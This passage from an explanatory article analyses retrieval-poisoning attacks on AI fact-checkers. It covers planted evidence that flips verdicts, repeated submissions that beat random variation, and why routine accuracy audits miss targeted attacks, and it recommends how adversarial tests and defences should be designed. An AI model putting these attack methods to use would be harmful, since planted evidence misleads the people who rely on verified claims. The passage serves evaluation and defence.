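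*ADMIT* produced five passages for less than a dollar, so an attacker's main obstacles are hosting the text, promoting it and the risk of exposure. Du and colleagues wrote that the cost of running campaigns and the danger of discovery had limited disinformation. Language models have reduced that cost, but not necessarily the danger of discovery. According to *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, coordinated promotion can make a false story more visible but also easier to flag.

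Attackers can reverse some correct verdicts without much skill. He and colleagues tested a crude attack that planted about eight copies of a single sentence as evidence. The sentence repeated the claim if it was false and denied it if it was true. The attack reversed 17.8% of DEFAME's correct verdicts and 14.6% of InFact's. Some of these verdicts might have changed on a second run even without the attack, because the researchers used a setting that lets a model's output vary.

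A state propaganda agency may be able to attack a verifier at almost no extra cost, because it already publishes pages to persuade readers and also gains if a fact-checker retrieves them. The fifth premise is therefore most plausible for organisations that already publish on a large scale and for anyone with a financial stake in a particular verdict.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Operators tend to judge a fact-checker by its accuracy over all claims, but an attacker cares about only a few of them. Let *a* be the accuracy without an attack, *s* the share of correct verdicts that the attack spoils, and *t* the share of claims that someone targets. If the attack never corrects a wrong verdict, and the targeted claims are otherwise no harder than the rest:

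accuracy on targeted claims = *a* × (1 − *s*)

overall accuracy = *a* × (1 − *t* × *s*)

Take a checker that is 90% accurate and an attack that spoils 55.8% of its correct verdicts, as Fact2Fiction did to DEFAME with about eight planted texts per claim. Accuracy on targeted claims falls to 0.9 × 0.442, or about 40%. If attackers target 2% of claims, overall accuracy falls only to 0.9 × (1 − 0.02 × 0.558), or about 89%. For 10,000 claims, the numbers are roughly:

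| Claims | Number | Correct without the attack | Correct with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 200 | 180 | 80 |
| Not targeted | 9,800 | 8,820 | 8,820 |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 8,900 |

A routine audit would probably miss the attack. A random sample of 500 claims would contain about ten targeted ones, and the sample's accuracy would typically vary by about 1.3 percentage points by chance, more than the one-point drop the attack causes.

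The 55.8% comes from a system running on GPT-4o-mini, and better models resist attacks more often. But weaker attacks are even harder to see in the average accuracy. If an attack corrupted only a quarter of the correct verdicts on targeted claims, accuracy on those claims would fall to 67.5%, while overall accuracy would stay at about 89.6%.

In the same formula, the fail rate applies only to claims that someone attacks, so a rate of 55.8% in an experiment doesn't mean that a deployed checker gets most of its verdicts wrong. Nobody knows the value of *t* for a public fact-checker. It would probably rise if platforms began to rely on the verdicts, since each verdict would then be worth more to an attacker.

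### What an adversarial test should report

A published success rate means little without the conditions behind it. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* criticises the many tests that give the attacker access to the model's internals, a large number of queries or repeated feedback. It calls for more tests with limited access and small budgets. Together with the five premises, this suggests what a useful test should report:

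- It should describe the attacker's access, including which sources the attacker can add to or edit and whether the attacker can see the target's verdicts and justifications.
- It should give the poisoning budget both as a number of texts and as a share of the collection, since a few texts can be 1% of a small collection but less than a millionth of a large one.
- It should report retrieval and verdicts separately, as the survey also recommends.
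- It should include attackers who know the defence and adapt to it.
- It should give results for claims the attacker would choose as well as for a random sample.
- It should repeat each check without an attack, so that readers can subtract the verdicts that change by chance.

Evaluators also need to replace test claims regularly. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Those fixes help anyone who asks the same questions, but repeating the test would make both products look safer than they are on new stories.

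A test must also separate the kinds of error, because their harms differ. False acceptance means that the system endorses a false claim, and false rejection means that it turns away a true one. Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are false claims backed by planted evidence and the rest are true. It can choose between two invented filters:

| Filter | False claims accepted | True claims turned away |
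|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 of 200 (10%) | 490 of 9,800 (5%) |
| Strict | 8 of 200 (4%) | 2,940 of 9,800 (30%) |

The strict filter would look better in a test on the planted evidence alone, because it accepts fewer than half as many false claims. But it prevents only 12 false acceptances and rejects another 2,450 true claims. That is worthwhile only if one false acceptance does more harm than about 204 false rejections, which might be true for a claim that a poisonous plant is safe to eat, but not for most claims about films. The survey recommends reporting robustness together with ordinary usefulness because a defence can look effective merely by rejecting a great deal.

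Researchers could also test the first two premises on the live web without spreading a harmful falsehood. They could publish pages about an invented product or place, as Bi and colleagues did in a closed collection, and measure how long the pages take to appear in search results and AI answers. The pages would still be false, so the researchers would need to label or remove them afterwards.

### Advice and automatic acceptance

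The harm from a wrong verdict depends on how the verdict is used. In advisory use, a person reads the verdict and its justification before deciding what to do. With automatic acceptance, software publishes, promotes or approves whatever gets a verdict of Supported.

Claude's answer about Volnoye shows how the explanation can help a person. Claude repeated the Russian claim, but also said that every report it had found came from Russian state media quoting the defence ministry, and that it had found no independent confirmation. A journalist who read that would know not to print the claim as fact, but software that reduced the answer to a single label could lose the warning.

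Warnings only help if people see them. In NPR's test, Meta AI answered a question about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying in France illegally by citing a report that the magazine *Le Point* had never published. The answer mentioned the lack of official confirmation only in its sixth paragraph. Having human reviewers treat a verifier's verdicts as advice also gives less protection if they have hundreds to get through and start approving them by habit.

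Automatic acceptance is also weak because an attacker can keep trying. If each submission has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 22 submissions passes is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. The attacker may not need to change the submission between attempts. When GDI asked Mistral Large eight times whether Russia had taken Volnoye, the answers ranged from finding no evidence of the capture to stating it as settled fact.

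An operator could run each check three times and accept a claim only if it passes every time. If the runs are independent, a false claim that passes one check 10% of the time would pass all three 0.1% of the time, while a true claim that passes one check 90% of the time would pass all three about 73% of the time. This works against random variation but much less well against planted evidence, because all three runs may read the same planted pages. Limiting how often people can submit the same claim, including reworded versions, would address repeated attempts more directly.

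*Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* proposes human review and stronger checks of the evidence and its origin for high-risk cases. The results on planted evidence suggest that these cases include claims about recent events, claims that rest on one source or on several new ones, and claims where a wrong verdict would do serious harm. The system could settle the rest automatically. Attackers would then try to make their claims look routine, so reviewers should also check a random sample of the claims that the system accepts by itself.

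The survey also recommends that systems record how they reached each decision. To help investigators detect planted evidence, the record should include the full text of every page the verifier read. Links alone may be useless by the time anyone investigates, because a hosting company can take a site down, a Wikipedia editor can reverse a false edit, and the attacker can replace a planted page as soon as the verifier has read it.
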